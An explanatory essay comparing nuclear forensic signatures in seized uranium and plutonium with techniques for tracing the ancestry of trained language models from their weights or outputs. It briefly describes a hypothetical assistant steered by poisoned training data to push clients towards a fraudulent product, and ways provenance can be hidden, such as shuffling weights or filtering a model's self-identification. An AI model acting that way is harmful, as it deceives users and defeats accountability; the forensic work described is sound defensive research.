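# Nuclear Forensic Signatures and Their Counterparts in Trained AI Models

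## What is a forensic signature, in nuclear material and in an AI model?

Nuclear forensics is the laboratory examination of nuclear or other radioactive material to work out what it is, and how, when and where it was made. Police, customs services and international inspectors use it when such material is found outside official control. Its oldest branch studies the debris of nuclear explosions. In 1949 the United States confirmed the first Soviet bomb test from particles that aircraft had collected on filters. The branch that studies intact material took shape in the early 1990s, after the Soviet Union broke up and smuggled uranium and plutonium began to appear in Europe. By the end of 2013, the trafficking database of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) listed 2,477 incidents. About sixty cases have led to a comprehensive forensic investigation, according to the handbook chapter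 *Nuclear Forensics* (Mayer and Glaser, 2015).

The examiners look for signatures, which are measurable properties that link a material to its origin, process or date. The term also applies fairly well to trained AI models. A model has a maker, a method and a date, and its files and behaviour keep some traces of them. Its maker may also have built it from someone else's model without saying so. Uranium is the better example for learning what a signature can establish, because laboratories have worked on real cases.

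### The powders from Ruse and Paris

On 29 May 1999, Bulgarian officers at the Ruse border crossing searched the car of a man driving home from Turkey to Moldova. They found a certificate of analysis marked "U235" in his bag and a lead cylinder inside an air compressor. The cylinder held a glass ampoule containing 4 grams of fine black powder. In July 2001, French security services heard that a well-known con man was offering 30 kilograms of highly enriched uranium in Paris. His car contained half a gram of black powder, also in a glass ampoule inside a lead cylinder. Both cylinders contained the same sort of yellow waxy material. *Nuclear Forensics*, a 2015 review by Keegan, Kristo and colleagues in *Analytical Chemistry*, describes both seizures and presents the laboratory results side by side.

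Isotopes are atoms of one element that differ in mass. Natural uranium is 99.27 percent uranium-238 and 0.72 percent uranium-235, and changing that mix much takes an enrichment plant or a reactor, since ordinary chemistry hardly affects it. Impurities are traces of other substances, which come from the ore, the chemicals a plant uses or the corrosion of its vessels. The size, shape and texture of the particles in a powder depend on how the plant precipitated and heated the material. Uranium-234 decays into thorium-230 at a fixed and very slow rate. Purifying uranium removes the thorium, so most of the thorium in a sample has formed since the last purification, and its amount can be used to date that purification.

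Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in the United States analysed the Ruse powder, and the French atomic energy commission analysed the one from Paris.

| Measurement | Ruse, 1999 | Paris, 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium-234 | 1.1762 ± 0.0035% | 1.17 ± 0.02% |
| Uranium-235 | 72.692 ± 0.027% | 72.57 ± 0.86% |
| Uranium-236 | 12.128 ± 0.020% | 12.15 ± 0.14% |
| Uranium-238 | 14.004 ± 0.026% | 14.11 ± 0.08% |
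| Plutonium per uranium | 2.8 parts per billion | 2.2 parts per billion |
| Date of last purification | November 1993 (± 50 days) | November 1994 (± 100 days) |

Both powders are well above the 20 percent uranium-235 threshold for highly enriched uranium. The 12 percent uranium-236 is unusual. This isotope forms when uranium absorbs neutrons in a reactor, and that much of it means the material had been reactor fuel that was later dissolved and reprocessed. Mayer and Glaser report that the Ruse uranium started out at about 90 percent uranium-235 and came from fuel that stayed in the reactor a long time. The few parts per billion of plutonium fit this history, because reactors produce plutonium and reprocessing leaves traces of it in the uranium.

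Two samples of ordinary natural uranium would have matching isotopes wherever they came from. A match at 72.7 and 12.1 percent is more informative, and Keegan and colleagues conclude that the powders had a similar origin, meaning the same country, facility and process. The match is good but not perfect, because the error ranges for uranium-238 only just touch, at 14.03 percent.

The powders' dates also differ by a year, more than the stated errors can explain. A single batch, purified once, should have a single date, so Keegan and colleagues say the dates "suggested" that the powders came from different batches. Their caution is right, because this kind of date, called a model age, assumes that purification removed all the thorium. Any thorium left behind makes the sample look older, so a single campaign that purified its uranium unevenly could in principle produce two dates.

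Accounts of the Ruse case differ in detail. Mayer and Glaser give 10 grams and 13 percent uranium-236, while Keegan and colleagues tabulate more precise measurements and name the laboratory. A third lead cylinder, containing 4.4 grams of highly enriched uranium, turned up in Moldova in June 2011. Nobody had reported an analysis of it when Keegan and colleagues wrote.

### Forensics, attribution and two kinds of signature

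Nobody has established which plant made the Ruse uranium, or where its lawful owners lost control of it. Mayer and Glaser use the case to separate nuclear forensics from attribution. Forensics in the strict sense covers measurements of the material and whatever came with it, and findings based on those measurements, such as "this impurity pattern is consistent with uranium mined from sandstone". Attribution combines these findings with police and intelligence evidence to try to reconstruct the material's origin and route and, if possible, identify the people involved. It can fail even when the laboratory work succeeds. In 1994, police at Munich airport arrested a traveller from Moscow with 363 grams of plutonium in his suitcase. Scientists dated the plutonium to about the end of 1979 and ruled out Western light-water reactors as its source, but the background of the affair, which involved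 people in Germany, Russia and Spain and the German foreign intelligence service, never became fully clear.

Mayer and Glaser also divide signatures by what an analyst needs to interpret them. A predictive signature can be interpreted without comparison samples. The standard example is the age of purified uranium, which can be determined from one sample because decay rates are the same everywhere. A comparative signature can be interpreted only by comparing it with material of known history. They liken it to a human fingerprint, which can identify someone only if there is a person or a file to match it with, and give the impurity pattern of natural uranium as their example.

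The Ruse and Paris comparison used both. Each purification date came from one powder alone. Theory is also enough to interpret the uranium-236, which shows that uranium has been in a reactor even if nobody knows which one. But the claim of a similar origin came from comparing the two powders, and naming the plant would have required a reference library, a collection of measurements on materials of known history. Such libraries were still at an early stage in 2015, and states hesitate to share their contents. Varga, Wallenius and colleagues (2021) report new reference materials for uranium ore concentrate since then, and growing use of machine learning to evaluate the data. Mayer and Glaser write that even with a library, a simple match between one unknown and one known sample is unusual. Analysts more often exclude facilities one by one.

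### How developers make a language model

A language model is a program that predicts how a piece of text continues. Most developers publish only part of how they make one, so a small model with a complete public record is useful here. Liu, Ranjan and colleagues (2026), in *Instella-MoE Technical Report*, describe one such model, trained on AMD chips, and release its code, its data mixtures and a saved copy from each major stage.

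Developers choose a tokenizer and an architecture before training. The tokenizer splits text into tokens, the words and word fragments that the model processes, using a fixed vocabulary that developers build from a sample of text. Liu and colleagues took their tokenizer, which has a vocabulary of 128,896 entries, from DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model. The architecture is the plan of the computation, including how many layers it has, how wide they are and how they connect. Their model has 27 layers. In 26 of them, each token passes through two sub-networks that every token shares and only 6 of 64 specialised ones, a design called "mixture of experts". An architecture does nothing until it has weights, the numbers that the computation multiplies by. Their model has 16 billion weights, and a developer who trains from scratch starts them at random values.

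In pretraining, the model predicts each next token in a very large body of text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights after each batch to reduce the error. Liu and colleagues used 7.1 trillion tokens of web pages, mathematics and code. They then used about 100 billion tokens weighted towards science and reasoning, training several versions on different mixtures and combining them into one. Another stage extended the length of text the model can handle from about 4,000 to 64,000 tokens. The result is a base model, which continues text fluently but has not yet learned to behave as an assistant.

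Post-training does that. The base model learns first from examples of good answers (supervised fine-tuning), then from pairs in which one answer is better than the other (direct preference optimisation), and then by trial and reward (reinforcement learning). Finally, Liu and colleagues trained it on guidance from several teacher models. They saved a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, after each of six stages.

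Finlayson (2026), in the university lecture *Accountability and Forensics in the Era of Closed Language Models*, sorts models by what the public can access: fully open models, whose weights, data and training code anyone can download; open-weight models, whose developers release the weights but keep the data and training private; and closed models, with which outsiders can only exchange text. Liu and colleagues count most of the strong downloadable models of 2026, such as Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4, as open-weight. An investigator examining one of these has the weights but little record of how the model was made.

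### Changing a finished model, and getting access to one

A finished model can also be used to make new models. Fine-tuning changes a model's weights by training it further, usually on a much smaller dataset. Pruning deletes weights, or whole blocks of them, that contribute little. Quantization stores each weight with fewer digits to save memory. Merging combines the weights of several models, often by averaging them. Because each method starts from existing weights, the new model descends from one or more earlier models, much as a fuel pellet descends from a batch of powder.

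In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a "teacher", and the student can learn much of the teacher's behaviour without receiving any of its weights. *Training Leaves Traces* (2026), which studies weight ancestry, treats two models that started from separate random values as unrelated, even if they share an architecture, training data or outputs. By that definition, a student trained from fresh weights does not descend from its teacher. Developers can also use distillation on weights that already have a long training history, as in Instella's last stage, and those weights still descend from Instella's own pretraining.

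What an investigator can learn about a model depends on access. Black-box access means access only to the model's inputs and outputs, and white-box access means having at least the weights. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) defines white-box access more strictly, to include the training data, settings and pipeline. It places grey-box access between the two, where the investigator has a deployed system's logs and prompts but not its weights. *Training Leaves Traces* works from weights alone, which is closer to the position of a laboratory that has an ampoule but no paperwork.

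Their running example is an AI assistant at a financial firm that begins to steer clients towards a fraudulent product. The company that made the model can test whether poisoned training data caused this, and the financial firm can examine its logs. An outside regulator sees little beyond the harmful answers and can draw only a weaker conclusion. Nuclear laboratories are rarely in the regulator's position, because they are usually given the material itself.

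### Who has compared the two fields?

The clearest explicit comparison comes from Deepesh Chaudhari, who founded the Machine Learning Model Attribution Challenge, a contest held in August and September 2022. Robust Intelligence's *Introducing the ML Model Attribution Challenge* (2022) sets out the rules. In the contest's fictional scenario, a thief has stolen and fine-tuned a language model that its owners never watermarked. Contestants had to match anonymous fine-tuned models to candidate base models. They could query the base models freely, but could reach the fine-tuned models only through an interface that counted each query. *Machine Learning Model Attribution Challenge* (Merkhofer, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2023) presents the findings.

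Writing about a year after the contest, Chaudhari called this "an approach akin to nuclear forensics" and proposed an international body modeled on the Nuclear Forensics International Technical Working Group, in which laboratory scientists, police and regulators cooperate. He noted that the comparison is weaker in two respects, because the intent behind a model's use is hard to determine and AI is far more widely available than nuclear technology. He compares the purpose of the work in both fields, which is to trace a harmful thing to its source so that someone is held responsible, but doesn't match particular nuclear signatures to particular properties of a model.

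Other writers compare AI forensics to other sciences. *Founding The Domain of AI Forensics* (Baggili and Behzadan, 2019) uses ballistics, proposing to identify a suspicious model's type and creators as an examiner identifies a gun and its owner. Cisco likens its Model Provenance Kit, a tool for checking whether two models share an origin, to a DNA test, and *modelDNA* (2026) makes the same comparison in its name. Two other works borrow ideas closer to nuclear science, though neither concerns forensic signatures. *Evidencing Unauthorized Training Data from AI Generated Content using Information Isotopes* (Qi, Yin and colleagues, 2025) uses "isotopes" for phrases that differ in wording but agree in meaning, by analogy with the labelled atoms that chemists follow through a reaction. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) adopts the IAEA's distinction between checking that a state's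 declarations are correct and checking that they are complete.

Matching each of uranium's signatures to a feature of an AI model is mostly an analyst's construction. Neither field has adopted these pairings, and they need to be tested because two things can easily be described in similar words.

### Five tests for a proposed counterpart

*Is the mark left without intent?* No one added uranium-236 to the Ruse powder on purpose; it was there because of the uranium's history. Some nuclear signatures are deliberate, such as the serial number on a sealed medical source, and models can have the equivalent. *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2025) describes training 24,576 secret question-and-answer pairs into a model with 8 billion weights, where they persist through ordinary fine-tuning. Such a mark helps an owner prove ownership, but it can't help identify a developer who wants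 to stay unknown and so never inserts one. Deliberate and unintended marks can also be hard to tell apart. *FALC* (Staeves, Jaisinghani and colleagues, 2026), a study of the evidence that AI systems leave for criminal investigators, finds that behaviour alone rarely shows whether a developer introduced a property on purpose.

*Does the signature survive later processing?* Keegan and colleagues note that each step from mine to reactor can create signatures or destroy them. Purification removes most of the impurities that came with the ore, but the proportions of the rare earth elements stay almost the same from ore to concentrate. For a model, the later steps are fine-tuning, pruning, quantization, merging and, most severe, distillation into a new set of weights. Finlayson warns that fine-tuning can erase a signature while leaving the model's abilities intact, which would help a thief hide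 where the model came from.

A forensic signature must differ between origins more than chance would produce. A uranium-235 content of 0.72 percent is easy to measure but doesn't show which mine the uranium came from. Models also have many features that don't identify their origin. Cisco points out that Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral all build from the same components, and Finlayson adds that similar data and architectures can make two models behave identically without any copying. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolic, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) accounts for this by comparing the agreement between two models' outputs with a baseline, the agreement found among unrelated models.

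Signatures in AI models, like those in nuclear material, can be predictive, meaning they can be read without a reference library, or comparative, meaning they need one. A team at Georgia Tech has built a tool, ZEN, that recovers a fingerprint from the memory of a running AI system and looks for it in a database of known open-source models. Like a nuclear library, the database can only match what it contains, and a secret base model will not be in it. Finlayson makes a similar point about any suspected copy, which has nothing to be compared with if the alleged original is unavailable.

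*Is it hard to alter or imitate?* Changing the isotopic mix of uranium takes an enrichment plant, a reactor or a supply of different uranium to blend in. A model's weights are numbers in a file that can easily be edited, and its outputs are even easier to change. In September 2024 Matt Shumer announced a new model, Reflection 70B. Three days later, in an exchange that Finlayson reproduces, a user alleged that the online version was really Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and that the operators were hiding this by deleting the word "claude" from its answers. Whether or not the allegation was true, a filter like that takes almost no effort to add. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* argues that present methods of tracing models are worth having even though people can get round them "with some effort", because fingerprints are useful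 in criminal cases too.

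## Does anything in a model survive later processing as isotopic ratios do?

After uranium is mined, processing plants dissolve it, precipitate it, roast it and press it into pellets. Each step changes its colour, particles or impurities but hardly changes the proportions of its isotopes, so nuclear forensic laboratories rely heavily on isotopic ratios. After a language model is pretrained, other developers fine-tune it, prune it, quantize it and merge it with other models, often without recording what they started from. If some property of the model survived all of this, an examiner could use it much as laboratories use isotopic ratios.

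### Why chemistry leaves isotopic ratios alone

Chemical reactions involve an atom's electrons, and atoms of every uranium isotope have 92 of them, so an acid dissolves uranium-235 and uranium-238 almost equally well. The two isotopes differ in mass by about 1.3 percent, which makes some reactions run slightly faster for one than for the other, but this shifts the ratio by only around a tenth of a percent. A uranium-235 content of 0.720 percent might become 0.721 percent. Plutonium isotopes are also chemically alike, so a reprocessing plant can use chemicals to separate plutonium from uranium but not plutonium-239 from plutonium-240.

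Larger shifts need physical processes. Enrichment plants separate uranium isotopes by their small difference in mass, usually by spinning uranium gas in long chains of centrifuges that each add a little to the separation. The plants produce some uranium with more than the natural 0.72 percent of uranium-235 and a larger amount with less, called depleted uranium. Reactors change the ratios by bombarding atoms with neutrons. Uranium-235 that absorbs a neutron without splitting becomes uranium-236, and uranium-238 that absorbs one becomes plutonium-239 after two quick decays. If the fuel stays in the reactor longer, some of that plutonium absorbs more neutrons and becomes plutonium-240 and plutonium-241.

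Mixing changes an isotopic ratio by simple averaging. One kilogram of uranium at 90 percent uranium-235, blended with 24 kilograms of natural uranium, makes 25 kilograms at about 4.3 percent. Radioactive decay also changes ratios, at a fixed rate. Uranium-235 has a half-life of 704 million years, so its decay over a few decades is negligible. Plutonium-241 has a half-life of about 14 years, but an analyst can correct for its decay because the rate is known.

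### Powders from Victoria and a bottle from Hanford

When police raided an illegal amphetamine laboratory in the Australian state of Victoria, they found 42.9 grams of bright yellow powder and 48.6 grams of dark green powder, both uranium oxide. Keegan and colleagues describe how Australia's national nuclear science organisation measured uranium-235 contents of 0.44 and 0.41 percent, which meant the uranium was depleted. Because Australia has no enrichment plant, the scientists could tell the police, without a sample from any other country, that the powders had not come from Australia. They also found uranium-232 and uranium-236, which meant that at least some of the uranium had been in a reactor.

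The isotopes rule out an Australian factory, but they don't show which of the enriching countries made the powders. The uranium may still have been mined in Australia, which exports it, and then depleted at a foreign plant.

The second case began with a safe in a waste trench at Hanford, in Washington State, where the United States produced most of its wartime plutonium. The safe held a glass bottle containing about 400 millilitres of clear liquid and several hundred milligrams of plutonium as a white precipitate. In *Nuclear Archeology in a Bottle*, Schwantes, Douglas and colleagues (2009) traced the plutonium to the X-10 reactor at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, rather than to a Hanford reactor. They did this by measuring the plutonium isotopes and comparing them with calculations of what a reactor produces as its fuel burns. With support from historical documents, they concluded that the bottle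 came from the first batch of plutonium that Hanford's T-Plant separated, on 9 December 1944.

Workers had dissolved the fuel, extracted the plutonium chemically and buried it, and more than sixty years later its isotopes still pointed to the reactor. Keegan and colleagues point out that the ratio of plutonium-239 to the heavier isotopes also depends on the energy and number of the neutrons in the reactor and on the enrichment of the fresh fuel, so different reactors can give similar ratios. This match was easier to make because only a handful of reactors existed in 1944.

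### What fine-tuning leaves in the weights

A model's weights are a more promising place to look for a lasting signature than its file hash or its behaviour. Fine-tuning starts with billions of weights that pretraining has already set, and it usually changes each of them only a little. A file hash, a short code computed from a file's exact contents, changes completely if a single weight changes. Behaviour is a poor candidate because changing it is usually the reason for fine-tuning.

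Researchers often measure the change with cosine similarity, which treats each model's weights as the coordinates of an arrow and compares the arrows' directions. A value of 1 means the arrows point in the same direction, and 0 means they are at right angles. Two random arrows often point in roughly similar directions in three dimensions, but in millions of dimensions their cosine is almost always very close to zero, so even a modest similarity between two large models is hard to attribute to chance.

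In *modelDNA*, Adil and Aamir report a cosine similarity of 0.9998 between Llama-2-7B, a Meta model with 7 billion weights, and Nous-Hermes, a fine-tuned version of it. A copy of Mistral-7B compressed to about 4 bits per weight had a cosine similarity of 0.998 with the original and 0.003 with an unrelated model of the same shape.

Comparing raw weights has a weakness, however. A model's layers contain thousands of internal units whose order is arbitrary, so someone can shuffle the units, along with their connections, without changing the model's answers. The cosine similarity between the original and shuffled weights then drops sharply. Thakur and Khoury avoid this in *Training Leaves Traces* by comparing a quantity that doesn't depend on the order.

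### The centered residual signature, step by step

Most language models are stacks of blocks. A list of numbers passes through the stack, and each block adds a correction to it. If x is the list going into a block, x + F(x) comes out, where F(x) is the correction. A skip connection is the path that carries x past the block unchanged, and a network with such paths is a residual network.

Part of F consists of two matrices, which are rectangular tables of weights. The input matrix, W₁, spreads the d numbers of x over a larger number of hidden units. In Llama-2-7B, d is 4,096 and there are 11,008 hidden units. The output matrix, W₂, brings the result back to d numbers. A nonlinear function sits between them, but the method ignores it and simply multiplies the matrices:

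M = W₂W₁

The product M is a d-by-d table that describes roughly how each number in the list affects every other. M is a sum with one term for each hidden unit, so shuffling the units doesn't change it.

Thakur and Khoury then remove part of M. The trace, written tr M, is the sum of the numbers on the diagonal, and I is the identity matrix, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. They subtract the average diagonal value from every diagonal entry:

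R = M − (tr M / d) I

A toy example with d = 2 shows the effect. Suppose a block in one model gives an M with rows (−3, 1) and (2, −1), and a block in an unrelated model gives rows (−2, 0) and (1, −4). The cosine between the two matrices is 0.68, because both have negative numbers on the diagonal. Their average diagonal values are −2 and −3. Subtracting each average from its matrix's diagonal leaves rows (−1, 1) and (2, 1) in the first and (1, 0) and (1, −1) in the second, and the cosine between these remainders is zero.

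Next they scale each remainder R to length 1, which gives the block's signature. They calculate the cosine between every signature in one model and every signature in the other, and a standard algorithm finds the one-to-one matching of blocks with the highest total cosine. Blocks with an unusually weak diagonal part count for less in the matching. If one model descends from the other and nobody has rearranged the blocks, each block should match the one in the same position. The lineage score is the average cosine over the matched blocks, which is close to 1 for closely related models and close to 0 for unrelated ones.

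### Why they throw the diagonal part away

The diagonal part turns up in every residual network that has been trained successfully. Thakur and Khoury demonstrated this, building on an earlier observation by Hyunwoo Park. They took the input and output matrices of a trained model, treated the pairings as unknown, and tried to match each input matrix to its partner by looking for products with a large trace for their size. They recovered every pair in models from six families, including GPT-2, LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. In untrained models, the same procedure matched at most 4 percent correctly.

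The skip connection is essential for pairing up the matrices. Two 24-block networks, one with skip connections and one without, reached similar error after training, but 100 percent of the matrices could be paired in the first and only 3 percent in the second, about what guessing would achieve. The method of setting the starting weights mattered much less. Six of the seven methods tested gave between 93 and 100 percent after training, and the seventh failed because its blocks shrank to almost nothing.

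They propose that a block with a skip connection only has to learn a correction. Its two matrices are the first and last steps in computing that correction, so training adjusts them together, and this coordination builds up along the diagonal. When they swapped the training updates between blocks, the effect fell by 68 percent. They call this account plausible but not proven.

Whatever the cause, a feature that all trained residual networks share can't be used to tell which models are related. Thakur and Khoury score their tests by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen related pair scores higher than a randomly chosen unrelated pair. The diagonal part alone gave 0.417, where 1.0 is perfect separation and 0.5 is random guessing. Removing it cut the average similarity between independently trained GPT-2-style models from 0.027 to 0.0015.

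The remainder behaves differently because the task does not determine it. A network can solve a problem equally well with a vast number of settings, and the one it reaches depends on its random starting values and the course of its training. Two models with the same architecture and data but different starting values end up with remainders almost at right angles.

### Tests on models of known ancestry

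Thakur and Khoury ran two controlled tests. For one, they trained two small networks and made 15 descendants of each by fine-tuning, adding noise, pruning and quantizing. They compared these with independently trained networks and with distilled students, which made 52 pairs, 30 related and 22 unrelated. The other test used language models of the GPT-2 type with about 30 million weights, trained on simple children's stories. It had 45 pairs, 21 related and 24 unrelated. The AUROC was 1.0 in both. The language models gave these scores:

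| Suspect model | Pairs | Average score | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantized to 8 or 6 bits | 6 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Fine-tuned with a small add-on (LoRA), then merged | 3 | 0.998 | 0.996 |
| Trained for one more pass through the data | 3 | 0.980 | 0.980 |
| Pruned by 30 to 70 percent | 9 | 0.937 | 0.855 |
| Distilled student | 3 | 0.002 | 0.001 |
| Independently trained | 21 | 0.003 | 0.000 |

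The plain cosine of the weights also scored 1.0 on both tests. The more elaborate method is therefore no more accurate for ordinary processing, and its advantage is in cases where someone has deliberately rearranged the weights.

They then tested public models, comparing Llama-2-7B with three known descendants and seven models that other groups had trained from scratch with the same architecture. Meta's chat version scored 0.995 and Vicuna, a fine-tuned chatbot, 0.996. CodeLlama scored only 0.336. Meta made it by training Llama 2 on about 500 billion more tokens, mostly code, a quarter as many as the 2 trillion used in the original pretraining.

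The seven unrelated models scored close to zero. According to the paper's text, all of them scored below 0.00005, but its list of results gives 0.0004 for OpenLLaMA-7B. The discrepancy doesn't affect the verdict, since CodeLlama's score is more than 800 times higher than even the larger figure.

Chance alone would produce scores about this low. For random matrices of width d, the typical cosine is about 1/d, so accidental similarity shrinks as models get wider. The highest scores between unrelated models also fell with width, from 0.20 in a larger set of tests on networks of width 48 to 0.004 for the language models of width 384 and 0.0004 for the public models of width 4,096. A faint resemblance is therefore stronger evidence of a relationship in large models than in small ones.

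The statistical evidence is weaker than an AUROC of 1.0 suggests. The method calls two models related if their score exceeds the highest score between the reference and a set of independently trained models. With seven independent models, the lowest false-match probability it can formally claim is one in eight. Adding more descendants of the same few models doesn't help, because they aren't independent, and for many architectures hardly any independently trained models exist. The language-model test had only three reference models.

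The method also needs both sets of weights, and the two models must have the same width and the same number of blocks. Swapping the models doesn't change the score, so the method can't show which came first. In the LLaMA-2 case, the examiner knows that the chat model is the descendant only because Meta has described how it made the model.

### Repeated processing and blending

Unlike an isotopic ratio, which survives any amount of chemical processing, the signal in a model's weights fades. In the small networks, pruning 85 percent of the weights reduced the lowest lineage score to 0.58. *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory* (2026) uses a different measure, a similarity score, on small image-recognition networks. The score dropped with every round of fine-tuning, but the similarity was still detectable after several. The number of rounds affected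 the score more than whether the new task resembled the old one.

Of the things done to models, merging has the closest counterpart in uranium processing, which is blending. A merged model's weights are roughly a weighted average of its parents' weights, just as a blend's uranium-235 content is a weighted average of its ingredients'. Thakur and Khoury built networks that mixed a reference model with an unrelated one in different proportions, and the lineage score rose steadily with the reference model's share.

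Adil and Aamir go further and estimate how much each parent contributed. From a list of candidate parents, they find the proportions, adding up to 1, that best reproduce the merged weights. This is difficult because the parents are usually fine-tuned versions of one base model and are nearly identical. They therefore subtract the base model's weights from those of the merged model and every candidate. This leaves the change made by each parent's fine-tuning, and changes from separate fine-tuning runs are usually nearly at right angles to each other, which makes them easy to tell apart.

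*modelDNA* tested this on merges whose makers had published the recipe. Monarch-7B combined three models in proportions of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, and the method recovered 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291, but *modelDNA* still labelled the result ambiguous. Two of the three parents had changed in almost the same way, and the merging method had added noise, so the blend fitted only slightly better than a single parent. In another case, the list of candidates included a model's more distant ancestors but not its immediate parent. The calculation then gave 0.44 to one of those ancestors, which reflects distant relatedness rather than a proportion in any recipe.

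Nuclear analysts also can't unmix a blend without some idea of what went into it. They have far less data to work with than Adil and Aamir, who fit their proportions to hundreds of thousands of sampled weights, while uranium has at most a handful of ratios.

### Models of different depth

The centered residual signature does not work on a model whose developer has added or removed blocks. *Ghost in the Transformer* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) handles this case with a coarser fingerprint called GhostSpec. It uses the four matrices that control attention, the part of each block that decides which earlier tokens to use. The method multiplies these matrices in pairs to get two products per block, then computes each product's singular values, which measure how strongly it stretches its input in different directions. It keeps the large singular values because earlier research had found that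 fine-tuning mainly alters the small ones. An alignment procedure then pairs up the layers of the two models being compared and skips any that have no counterpart, at a small penalty.

GhostSpec reached an F1 score of 0.987 on 55 model pairs built around Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B. F1 combines the share of reported relatives that are real with the share of real relatives found, and 1 is perfect. The method detected Sheared-Llama, a pruned descendant of Llama 2 with only 1.3 billion weights, with a similarity of 0.89, while a direct comparison of the weights gave zero.

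The 0.987 is somewhat inflated, because Wang and colleagues chose the threshold that worked best on the same 55 pairs. The coarser fingerprint also produces more coincidental similarities. OPT-6.7B, an unrelated model, scored 0.50 against Llama-2-7B. Llama-2-13B and Qwen1.5-14B, which come from different companies and have no known connection, scored 0.78. Singular values measure how strongly a matrix stretches its input but not in which directions, so matrices that do entirely different things can have similar singular values. These values may also reflect how a developer trains its models, which would make two models from one laboratory look alike even if they shared no weights.

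### A mark from before training

In *SeedPrints*, Tong, Wang and colleagues (2025) looked for a trace older than any of these. Before training starts, a program fills the weights with random numbers generated from a single number called the seed. The researchers fed 10,000 sequences of random tokens to an untrained model. It strongly favoured some tokens as the next one, though they had expected it to favour none. About 20 percent of the vocabulary accounted for its choices on 80 percent of the inputs. Models started from different seeds favoured different tokens.

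Training changes these preferences so much that the correlation between a trained model's preferences and those of its untrained starting point was only about 0.006. But the correlation levelled off there instead of falling to zero, and thousands of inputs are enough to detect it. The test checks whether two models rank the random inputs similarly for the outputs they are least likely to choose, since these outputs are steadier during training.

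Four models were trained on the same text in the same order, starting from different random seeds. The test linked each trained model to its own starting point and found no significant link to the others'. Since only the seed differed, this is good evidence that the signal comes from the random start. The test also linked CodeLlama to Llama 2, but only narrowly. The probability of a result that strong by chance was 0.002, against a cut-off of 0.01. For Vicuna, which had far less additional training, it was around 10⁻⁹⁶.

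The practical gain is small. On a benchmark of 58 models, Tong and colleagues' method scored 0.992 for separating related models from unrelated ones, while two simpler weight comparisons scored 0.995 and 0.994. Programmers also have favourite seeds, such as 42, and two developers working independently with the same seed, code and architecture would begin with identical weights. A test for a shared starting point could then lead to a false accusation of copying.

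### Testing ancestry from outputs alone

All the methods so far need the weights. If a company offers a model only as an online service, an examiner has to work from its answers. Nikolic and colleagues send the suspect model and a possible parent the same short, random prompts, avoiding any with an obvious continuation, and count how often both produce the same next token. If T is the number of prompts, their similarity is

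μ = (number of matching tokens) / T

For the baseline, they use the same method to measure how often the suspect agrees with control models that are not its ancestors. They name a parent only if its agreement with the suspect is significantly higher than that of every control, after correcting for multiple tests.

They tested this on two collections of public models, 483 of them derived from other models in the collections. With 3,000 prompts per model, 90 to 95 percent of the parents they named were correct, and they found 80 to 90 percent of the real relationships. More prompts found more relatives but also produced more mistakes, because the test also picked up resemblances unrelated to descent. In the more varied collection, with only four controls chosen at random, fewer than 10 percent of the named parents were correct. A coding model needs other coding models as controls, or normal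 similarities between coding models will look like proof of copying.

The test's accuracy also depends on the prompt format. Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026), in *Stemma*, repeated the test on 770 pairs of models. When the original was a base model, they queried it with plain text but queried many of the suspects in their usual chat format. In those cases, the test separated related from unrelated models with an AUROC of 0.461, no better than guessing. When they used plain text for every model, the AUROC was 0.988 over all the pairs.

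Their own method borrows an idea from scholars of ancient manuscripts, who use shared mistakes to work out which copies descend from which. They start with 3,000 multiple-choice questions and pick 40 that the original model gets wrong consistently and confidently, and that an unrelated model doesn't get wrong in the same way. In one example, a fine-tuned version of Qwen-2.5-7B chose the same answer as the original on 39 of the 40 questions. An unrelated model did so on 10, the number expected from random guessing among four options. Over all 770 pairs, the method scored 0.967. It identified 88 percent of the related pairs and wrongly flagged 1 percent of the unrelated pairs. Zhang and colleagues did not test it against an opponent who knew which set of questions they drew from.

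Even a reliable test of outputs measures resemblance, which can have causes other than descent. *TokenPrint* (2026) warns that independent models trained on overlapping text may be as similar as a model and its fine-tuned descendant. Tests of weights have the opposite problem, because they miss a distilled student trained from new random values.

### How close is the parallel?

The fine structure of a model's weights persists somewhat as isotopic ratios do. Fine-tuning, quantization and moderate pruning leave it almost unchanged, much as chemical processing leaves isotopic ratios, and merging dilutes it in proportion. Long additional training does alter it, as neutron exposure in a reactor alters isotopic ratios. Nuclear analysts can often calculate the effect of a given exposure, but nobody has a comparable formula for converting CodeLlama's value of 0.336 into an amount of extra training.

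The bigger difference is in what an examiner can learn from a single sample. The Victorian powders were evidence by themselves, because physics limits the ways uranium can end up with 0.44 percent uranium-235. A model's weight-ancestry signature is a long list of numbers that becomes informative only when a second model has nearly the same list.

Comparing weights can identify a model's particular ancestor, but it reveals little about how anyone made that ancestor. Two large models whose weights agree closely almost certainly descend from the same file, or at least started from the same random weights. In this respect the evidence is more like a DNA match between relatives than like an isotopic ratio. Isotopes can identify a kind of facility but often not the particular one, and two batches of uranium from the same plant can have the same isotopes without ever having been in the same container.

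The strong diagonal that Thakur and Khoury discard is more like an isotopic signature than the part they keep. It shows that a pair of matrices was trained together in a network with skip connections, much as uranium-236 shows that uranium has been in a reactor, and an examiner can see it in a single model without a reference sample. But almost every modern language model has skip connections, so finding the diagonal in one is about as informative as finding 0.72 percent uranium-235, the natural proportion, in uranium ore.

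## Do matching architectures or similar weights prove a common origin?

A fuel pellet is a cylinder of uranium dioxide about a centimetre across, and an examiner can learn a good deal about it with a ruler and a magnifying glass. Each reactor design requires a particular diameter, because the pellets have to slide into the metal tubes that hold the fuel. Many designs also require a shallow dish in the end faces, which gives the hot centre room to swell, and some require a hole down the middle, which keeps the centre cooler. In one case, analysts used the pellets' size, dished faces, central hole and uranium-235 content to identify fuel for the RBMK-1500, a more powerful version of the reactors at Chernobyl. Only two RBMK-1500s ever operated, both at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania, so the reactor type pointed to that plant.

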